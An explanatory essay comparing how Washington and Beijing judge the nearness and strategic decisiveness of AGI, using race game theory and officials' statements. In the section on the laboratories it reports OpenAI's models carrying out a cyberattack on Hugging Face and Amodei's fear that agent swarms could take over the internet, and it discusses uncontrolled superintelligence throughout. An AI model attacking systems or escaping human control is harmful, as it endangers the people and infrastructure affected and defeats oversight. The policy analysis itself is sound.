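# When the United States and China Disagree About How Near and Decisive AGI Is

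## What two governments can disagree about when they disagree about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers. Many analysts hold that Washington treats AGI as near and likely to settle which country dominates, while Beijing treats AI mainly as a tool to spread through its economy. The difference matters because a government that thinks AGI is near and decisive has reasons to hurry, or even to attack, that a skeptical government lacks.

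In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down rests on a view of how people in China think about AI, and Thompson has heard many people in the industry defend it right after admitting that they are not China experts.

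### The terms

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Later definitions set different thresholds. Some expert surveys ask about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Part of any disagreement about dates may therefore come from different definitions. Two officials could expect the same progress but give dates many years apart if one is thinking of a typical worker and the other of the best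 living mathematician.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. The usual account is that it would arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. People who accept this account can still picture the process differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Americans tend to imagine sudden, explosive progress within software, while Chinese researchers tend to imagine slower progress through robots and feedback from the physical world.

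A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a decisive military lead would require a jump in capability too fast for other states to match and a way to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They deliberately apply this to superintelligence rather than AGI. A state might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it led in building it. If Washington and Beijing do disagree, much of their disagreement could depend on whether a speaker means AGI or superintelligence.

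### Four beliefs that can come apart

"Believing in AGI" combines several beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it gives a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or will race. They treat the danger of the technology itself separately, as a downside. To compare two governments, it helps to regroup these points into four beliefs: when AGI will arrive, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of it would be, and what the rival is thinking.

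Two governments can disagree about **the timeline**, meaning when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Suppose both believe that the winner takes everything and that an uncontrolled system would be a catastrophe, but one expects AGI in three years and the other in twenty-five. The first treats it as an emergency, and the second as one research priority among many.

**The winner's advantage**, W, is how much worse it is to come second than first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a state that wins safely a payoff of 1 and a state that loses safely a payoff of 1 − W. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, but still gets 0.8 if W is 0.2, because new medicines and economic growth spill over. Two governments could both expect AGI in 2030 and fear it equally, while one thinks the winner could disarm everyone else and the other thinks it would have an equivalent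 system within months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues for something like the second view, on the grounds that AI development has no clear finish line and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

**The cost of lost control**, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, measured against the value of winning safely. At C = 1, it would be as bad as winning safely is good. Roussel and colleagues let C go higher, since human extinction would outweigh any strategic gain, and they apply it to both states, whoever built the system. They also assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so the expected payoff of such a win is 0.85 − 0.15C. Two governments could therefore agree on the date and on W but value the same win differently. If one thinks losing control would mean a severe accident (C = 1) and the other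 thinks it would mean extinction (C = 20), they value the win at 0.7 and −2.15 respectively.

C covers only the severity of a disaster. The 15 percent reflects its likelihood, which governments can also disagree about. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two they disagree about, because a government that considers the disaster terrible but next to impossible will behave much like one with a low C.

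**The second-order belief** is what one state thinks the other state believes. Suppose both governments privately consider AGI decades away and W small, but each is sure the other thinks AGI is near and W large. Each may then start a crash programme that it would not have started otherwise, to keep up with a rival that isn't racing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the general point that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the real one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AGI, arguing that even if a disarming first strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival is close to being able to carry one out could motivate an attack.

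These beliefs tend to go together. Somebody who expects fast recursive self-improvement will lean towards an early date and a high W, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the same speed makes losing control most likely. But two governments that both believe in AGI can still combine them differently. One with a high W and a low C is eager to race, while one with a high W and a high C is afraid of both losing and winning.

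### Whose belief?

"Washington believes" and "Beijing believes" are shorthand, because a president, a commerce ministry, a general staff and the head of an AI company can hold different views, and national policy need not match any of them. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as one rational actor but concede that this is a simplification, because an American party facing a presidential election every four years may prefer what helps it keep power to what serves the country in the long run. Armed forces may also think there is more to defend than ministers do. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that every few years there was a new territory to guard as a gateway to India, and that he did not know how much further the General Staff would go.

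In both countries, companies may be more convinced about AGI than the government is. An essay in The Wire China judged the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI at a time when commissions and think tanks were urging an AGI Manhattan Project. The headline of Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* attributes the American race to companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier on this, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think, noting that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies have become convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence.

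A foreign observer has trouble telling a company's decisions from its government's, because huge data centres look much the same from abroad whether a cabinet or a few chief executives ordered them.

### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. In the tables below, state A picks a row, state B picks a column, and A's payoff comes first. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, except where a calculation uses their sizes.

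The **prisoner's dilemma** is the game that advocates of racing usually have in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their view with these payoffs, before arguing against it:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises don't help much in a single round, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

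In a **trust dilemma**, each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. It also goes by the name of stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence has this form, since racing brings risks of war and lost control that nobody wants:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
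|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does best by matching the other. If the other side holds back, restraint yields 10 and racing 2; if it races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will too is greater than one in nine.

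That low threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If that payoff is −50 instead, meaning subjugation, and the others stay the same, A needs to be about 86 percent sure that B will hold back too. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters. A man who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his friends. A government with a high W can therefore want joint restraint and still find it too dangerous to be the first to hold back.

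Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends partly on beliefs about catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, calculates the point at which one becomes the other. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent and a trust dilemma when it is above. So if one government puts the chance at 3 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first would see a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust dilemma, even though the technology is the same.

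The **security dilemma** describes where such payoffs can come from. As Jervis defines it, much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Nobody needs to want conquest. Suppose each state starts with 5 units of safety, a large AI programme adds 1 to its owner's safety, and the same programme takes 2 away from the neighbour:

| Security dilemma | B does not build | B builds |
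|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **A builds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only because of the side effect. If each programme lowered the other country's payoff by just half a unit, both could build and end up at 5.5, and there would be no dilemma. The size of the side effect depends partly on what each government believes. A government that considers AGI decisive may see a serious threat in a rival's new data centre, while one that doubts this may see a subsidy for industry.

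Planners can also overlook the outcome in which both sides hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building a line after comparing the results if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it omitted the case in which neither did.

### The common claim and what people draw from it

Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the usual contrast in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*: the United States tends to define the competition as a race toward AGI, while China concentrates on building AI into its physical economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that industry constraints and Beijing's policy have both pushed Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects several versions of the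 contrast and says that analysts see "distinct theories of value" in the two countries. The two analysts in Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) also draw the contrast, and they urge the United States to put more weight on practical uses.

Suppose the contrast holds, and call the more convinced state the believer and the other the doubter. One argument is that the believer will then race early, because the doubter may not stay unconvinced. Jervis stresses that leaders change, that their views change, and that no government can bind its successors. The believer may speed up now because it expects the doubter to speed up later, which is preemptive racing. It may go further and take preventive action, using sabotage, coercion or force to stop a rival before it gains an advantage. Katzke and Futerman think the believer could also be attacked, since a state that saw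 a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival might risk a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. A rival unaware of what superintelligence could do would have no such motive, so the believer is protected from such a strike for as long as the doubter remains unconvinced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a state that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only protection. The first state then takes the opponent's response as proof that it was right. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and can easily miscalculate.

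The hopeful argument starts from the same disagreement. If China is not trying to build AGI quickly, then on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's analysis America no longer has an urgent reason to race, and in a trust dilemma a country does best to hold back when its rival does. A restraint agreement, a mutual commitment to limit the most capable AI systems, might also require little sacrifice, since the government that doubts AGI is near would be giving up something it doesn't expect to have soon, and the government that believes it is near would be getting a promise it values highly.

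## How far Washington treats AGI as near and decisive

In its strong form, the claim about Washington is that it believes the first nation to reach superintelligence wins everything. The journalist VandeHei (2026) describes American thinking in almost those words in *Inside China's mind on AI*. This is his own summary, and officials' statements since late 2024 support only part of it.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

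The clearest official call for an AGI race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress but has no power to start such a race. In November 2024 all 12 commissioners voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that equal or beat humans in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

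The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of conviction about AGI than it looks, because the commissioners were approving a whole report with 32 recommendations. The second was to end duty-free entry for online purchases worth less than $800. The AGI recommendation sets no date, and the report's introduction mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that China subsidises, alongside batteries and aviation.

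Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to move first. Asked whether humans might lose control of such a system, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one and that there would be risks to confront along the way, but he did not say whether anyone could control it.

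Kuiken had also told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. A government that reasoned this way would have grounds to race almost regardless of what its spies reported, because a lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI project would not reassure it.

### The AI Action Plan

Eight months later, the Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan does not propose a Manhattan Project or use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", but it does describe a race for "global dominance". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed its introduction, argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. They compare this to winning the space race. The comparison suggests that winning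 would be valuable but not decisive, since the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

Much of the plan would fit the view that analysts usually attribute to Beijing. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to getting the most from AI, and names healthcare as a sector that lags. It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely American and rival security services use AI tools. It would export American chips, models and standards so that allies don't come to depend on Chinese ones. The government's web summary, also headed *America's AI Action Plan*, attributes growth and new jobs to the uses of technology. The plan's three signatories promise that AI will complement American workers rather than replace them, which is hard to reconcile with expecting machines that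 match skilled people at most cognitive work.

The missing word proves little, though. The plan also says America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and pioneer whatever comes after today's language models. It aims to deny adversaries advanced computing power, and it orders the collection of intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Officials would want all of this whether they privately expected AGI by 2028 or thought of AI as a technology comparable to the internet.

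### Bessent on losing to China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned at an event on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away in AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In a fuller Chinese-language account, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), he names the $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield among the things that would no longer matter.

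According to the same account, Bessent was answering a question about how to keep building data centres when local people object to them. He then gave the AI companies a D-minus for their dealings with those communities. Somebody defending unpopular construction has a motive to make the stakes sound high, so the remark is somewhat weaker evidence of what he believes. But he has told other audiences much the same. In May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

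It is harder to tell whether Bessent has superintelligence in mind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that, in Bessent's view, a China with superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the country in permanent subservience. That would put W, the winner's advantage, close to 1. But Sheehan was paraphrasing Bessent and doubts the idea himself, and Bessent's remarks on 8 September were about China pulling away in AI and did not mention a threshold.

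In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. If a lead of that size were decisive, the United States would already have won, so he must be imagining either a far larger gap or a future point at which a few months matter enormously. Concern about a larger gap could be an ordinary worry about falling behind in an important industry, while expecting such a point would be a belief about superintelligence.

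### Trump from September to November

On 14 September President Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. A week later he again dismissed the warnings and promised to speed up "super intelligence", Raw Story reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

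Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which mostly explains why he can call the danger imaginary and then promise more of what is supposed to cause it. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", and the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explained that he "has tried to rebrand AI as 'super intelligence'". Other officials also use the term. On 10 November Bessent spoke of a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", which *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes as the administration's preferred term for AI. So most mentions of superintelligence in American speeches from this autumn refer to AI in general.

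The task force doesn't settle the matter either. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member, which would make sense if the White House expected a strategic shock. But its members also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, and its duties include outreach to consumers and religious organisations. In his announcement, Trump gave it the goal of keeping America in the lead in a technology that, he wrote, many call bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. The comparison implies very large effects, but industrialisation and the internet both spread over decades and enriched many countries besides the ones where they began.

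According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), AI appeals to Trump for simpler reasons. It gives him a race with China that America is winning, a historic building boom, a rising stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. AI could provide all of these even if it stopped well short of superintelligence.

In two months, Trump went from calling the danger of AI a hoax to calling it manageable. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him as opposing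 "any form of robust regulation" while acknowledging that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. His commitment to American leadership didn't change in that time, and it explains his statements better than a changing belief in superintelligence does.

### The laboratories

The people who talk most openly about AGI run the companies that build frontier models and pay for most of the work. Two days before Trump's "hoax" posts, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. According to ABC News, he feared that a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness and asked the government to help with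 international coordination. Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

The Americans who most clearly expected recursive self-improvement wanted to slow down, while President Trump, who dismissed their fears, wanted to speed up. This makes it hard to describe the United States as uniformly believing that AGI is near and decisive. Amodei expects a short timeline and warns that losing control would be catastrophic, whereas Trump talks about leadership and treats the catastrophe as fiction. Technology executives are divided too, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, calls the risks overblown.

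Sheehan told Thompson that AGI has always been the anchor for how everybody in America sees AI, so people treat each safety incident or solved mathematics problem as a clue to whether AGI is close. His description fits the laboratories and the debate around them better than the Action Plan. But American companies can race to AGI even if the government never uses the term, provided it removes obstacles to building their data centres and leaves their models largely unregulated.

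### The case that organisations set the pace

The strongest American dissent comes from people who think AI will matter a great deal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the models improve. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

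If they are right, W should be fairly small. A country whose models are six months behind loses little when its hospitals and ministries need years to reorganise around either the older or the newer models. The chasm also matters, because imposing one's will on a nuclear power is an extremely open-ended task, and excellence at code and mathematics might not carry over to it.

The argument is weakest where an attacker can do harm without AI being widely adopted. OpenAI's models were able to attack Hugging Face without the company first reorganising. A state might likewise gain a dangerous advantage in hacking from one model and a small team, long before AI had changed its economy. Kapoor and his colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It would reduce that advantage, but only if governments built it in time.

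The three researchers are closer to the Action Plan than to Amodei on the importance of adoption. But they want to reform institutions, whereas the administration's plan relies more on removing rules.

### Washington's four beliefs

**Timing.** Senior officials expect large effects soon but have not publicly committed to a date for AGI. The closest thing to a forecast is Bessent's remark in the Miami Herald in April that it would take "a year, maybe 18 months" before AI began to define daily life much more broadly, which could happen without AGI. The Action Plan describes AI as at an "early stage".

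Officials put the winner's advantage, W, high, and higher in speeches than in written policy. Taken literally, Bessent's words imply that W is near 1, but a plan to capture the largest ecosystem and sell it to allies makes sense even if W is much lower. The formal definition of W covers both the harm to the loser if America loses and the harm to the loser if China does, but Bessent says only that losing would ruin America, not that an American win would leave China helpless.

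The "hoax" posts are about how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence is, and don't show how bad Trump thinks one would be. In practice the administration gives the danger little weight, though more than the posts suggest. The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it funds research on control, mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. It also warns that frontier models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. The government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in October Bessent said that the laboratories must take responsibility for their risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. These concerns are mostly about misuse and accidents, which are serious but far less so than extinction.

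**Beliefs about China.** Officials are surest that China is an adversary, but less consistent about how close it is in the AI race. A news report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) quotes Banks as saying that America must not lose the race to its "biggest adversary", and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee as describing China as the "supervillain". In the same month that he put the lead at three to six months, Bessent dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up fast, citing Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By late May he said China was "trailing substantially", as quoted in IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*.

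These officials often say that China wants to win, but they rarely discuss what China thinks the prize is, whether superintelligence or factories full of robots. Bessent did offer one theory of Beijing's motives in May, telling an interviewer that China was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead. If he is right, an American slowdown would weaken China's reason to negotiate.

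## How far Beijing treats AGI as near and decisive

Specialists on China disagree about whether its leaders take AGI seriously. Some think Beijing wants AI mainly for its uses in factories, hospitals and government offices. Others think it already treats AGI as a national project. A third view is that many Chinese companies believe in AGI but the government doesn't, or doesn't yet.

### The case that applications come first

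In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for building AI into science, industry, consumption and public administration. Sheehan told Thompson that AI+ is China's biggest AI policy of recent years, and that Xi Jinping thinks AI can help a huge number of industries. He added that people who work on AI safety have long been drawn to the conclusion that AGI is coming, but China's leaders have not, so they judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind.

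Beijing is closer to being undecided than to disbelief, so its leaders could change their policy quickly if, say, a Chinese laboratory showed them a model that did most of its own research.

Xi has asked for practical results from AI. The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI called for companies to lead the work, for AI research to merge with industry, and for AI to upgrade old industries and open up new ones. This detail comes from a footnote in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, even though that paper argues that Beijing's strategy centers on AGI.

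The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues in the same direction. Yang Jianlei quotes a passage from it in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of commentaries in the Party magazine 红旗文稿 ("Red Flag Manuscript"). In that passage, the planners want to deepen and extend AI+ by using China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many settings for applying AI. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production and denies that people want to build a separate mind. Yang also warns of strategic misjudgement if the public keeps believing either that machines will replace people or that algorithms can solve everything.

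Some Chinese academics are openly sceptical about superintelligence. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who talks often with officials at the state planning commission, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di says Americans are waiting for a large model to suddenly become enlightened, while Chinese AI is more like an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs. He suspects that AI may get ever closer to superintelligence without reaching it. The scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts even the nearer benefits. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang argues that the productivity gains have gone mostly to data-centre operators and software developers, while other industries have stagnated.

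Chinese companies also behave much as this reading predicts. Brookings finds them competing over efficiency, adoption and physical products, including robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones that can order a meal by operating apps. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the story of a race to AGI misleading and attributes long-term development goals to Beijing. But the companies' behaviour is weak evidence of official opinion, because American limits on chip sales would push them towards efficiency whatever their government believed.

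China could put applications first and still care a great deal about winning. Sheehan says AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most. Di expects AI to be at least as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution, and wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win over as many countries as possible, even at a loss. Di therefore sees a real advantage for the winner, but it consists of customers and influence. The losing country could spend the next decade trying to win these back, a chance it would not have if its rival gained a decisive strategic advantage.

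### The case that AGI is already central

The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, argues that Beijing can pursue both AGI and applications. It says deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, frontier breakthroughs free China from depending on foreign technology, and each helps fund or justify the other. If so, evidence that China is installing AI in factories doesn't count against an interest in AGI.

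Evidence of that interest goes back several years. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. Its director, the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to pool computing power, create open training data, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025.

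CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in its response to opinion pieces by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan. Both had criticised America's fixation on AGI and praised China for putting AI to use. CSET agrees that China spreads AI through society faster than the United States does, but says it has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It says China is funding several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect computers to brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots or other machines. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring the embodied route.

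All this is good evidence that Chinese officials consider AGI possible and worth funding, but much weaker evidence that they think it is near. Governments have funded fusion power for decades without planning their economies around its arrival. Provincial programmes can also have local motives, such as attracting companies in a fashionable industry. In Anhui, the organisers offered large subsidies to winning teams that moved their projects to the province.

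### What the planning documents call it

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and the rest means "artificial intelligence". According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, *tongyong* suggests wide use and lacks the sweeping ambition of the English phrase. A Chinese official who promises to develop 通用人工智能 could therefore mean AI that works in many industries, without having any threshold of human ability in mind.

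The table shows how the term and its near relatives appear in the passages that the Jamestown Foundation and 红旗文稿 reproduce.

| Document | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | 通用人工智能 | A subject for mathematical models and theory |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | 通用人工智能, including in the title | A goal to explore through embodied and brain-inspired systems |
| Shanghai notice, 2025 | "AGI" in Jamestown's translation | A heading for five fields: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence |
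| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型, "general large models" | Models for many uses, paired with models for one industry |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | Agents, scientific models, an "intelligent economy" | Tools for industry, research, government and consumers |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "AI+" | Spreading AI through the economy and government |

The term for AGI appears in the research plan and the city programmes, but not in the passages from the three national texts of 2025 and 2026. Those passages are too few to show that the term is absent from a document as long as a five-year plan, but they do show what Jamestown bases its case on. Jamestown counts the June 2025 meeting as proof that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, although the ministry meant general-purpose models as opposed to models for, say, steelmaking. Jamestown also describes the AI+ plan's agents and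 scientific models as "AGI-adjacent" and connects them to the plan's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. An official could pursue those milestones while expecting only better versions of today's models.

Even Jamestown's use of the term 通用人工智能 is uncertain. It writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, but the phrase it quotes from the 2017 plan contains the full term. The claim and the quotation are consistent only if the term can mean either AGI or general AI in a looser sense.

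Translation also affects how decisive Xi seems to think AI is. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Jamestown translates in one place as seizing "the decisive opportunity" and in another as gaining the upper hand. The Chinese phrase is about moving early and winning an advantage. It has no word for "decisive", and a leader could use it about other industries, such as electric cars.

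Confusion can start on the American side too. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Trump uses the term for AI in general, so a Chinese diplomat may repeat it to an American counterpart only out of politeness.

### AGI through robots

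Zilan Qian finds, in the essay that Thompson quotes, that even Chinese researchers who clearly mean human-level AI often expect it to come through robots rather than a sudden speed-up in software. A robot that drops a cup might adjust its grip and share the correction with thousands of other robots, so progress would depend partly on how many robots were in use.

CSET names several leading scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, who think embodied AI is the most likely path to some early form of AGI. They reason that a physical environment keeps an AI's beliefs tied to reality, supplies unlimited data, helps it learn without supervision and lets many agents share what they learn.

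CSET finds that Chinese scientists see no contradiction between pursuing AGI and deploying AI applications, and that they have begun to combine the two across a whole city. If they are right, much of the argument about which one China wants becomes unnecessary. A government that fills its factories with robots under AI+ would also be collecting the experience from which it expects AGI to develop.

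Expecting AGI through robots should also affect beliefs about timing and about W, the winner's advantage. Robots take time to build, and physical experiments can't be sped up a thousandfold. Someone who expects AGI to come this way has less reason to think one country will leap ahead in a few months, as most arguments for a decisive advantage require. But a lead in robots could last longer, because a rival that might copy a stolen model in days would need years to reproduce a supply chain.

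Qian points out that each country's idea of AGI suits the resources it already has. China has many manufacturers and few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse. Qian worries that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building. An American analyst looking for a secret cluster of chips might mistake a Chinese AGI programme for industrial policy, and a Chinese analyst might dismiss an American laboratory's automated research as a story for investors.

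### The companies

The clearest Chinese statements of belief in AGI come from people who run AI companies. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025, when he called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal", as quoted by the Jamestown Foundation.

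Others talk about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Chorzempa told Thompson that executives at other labs talk on earnings calls about trying to achieve it. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

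These statements vary in strength. A model that trains itself could mean a runaway loop, or it could mean that software now generates the practice problems, grades the answers and schedules the next training run. "A very plain idea" sounds more like the second. A company can automate its research this way and still expect steady progress. Wu's statement is harder to read as a modest claim, and it is an exception to the blogger's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

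The speakers also have a reason to promote their companies, since earnings calls are for investors and so was Liang's meeting, though it was private. Di claims that Chinese AI companies, unlike American ones, depend on paying customers and don't need to tell stories to the capital markets, but names DeepSeek as one that has followed the Americans into general-purpose AI. The best reason to believe Liang is that DeepSeek also says publicly that AGI is its goal.

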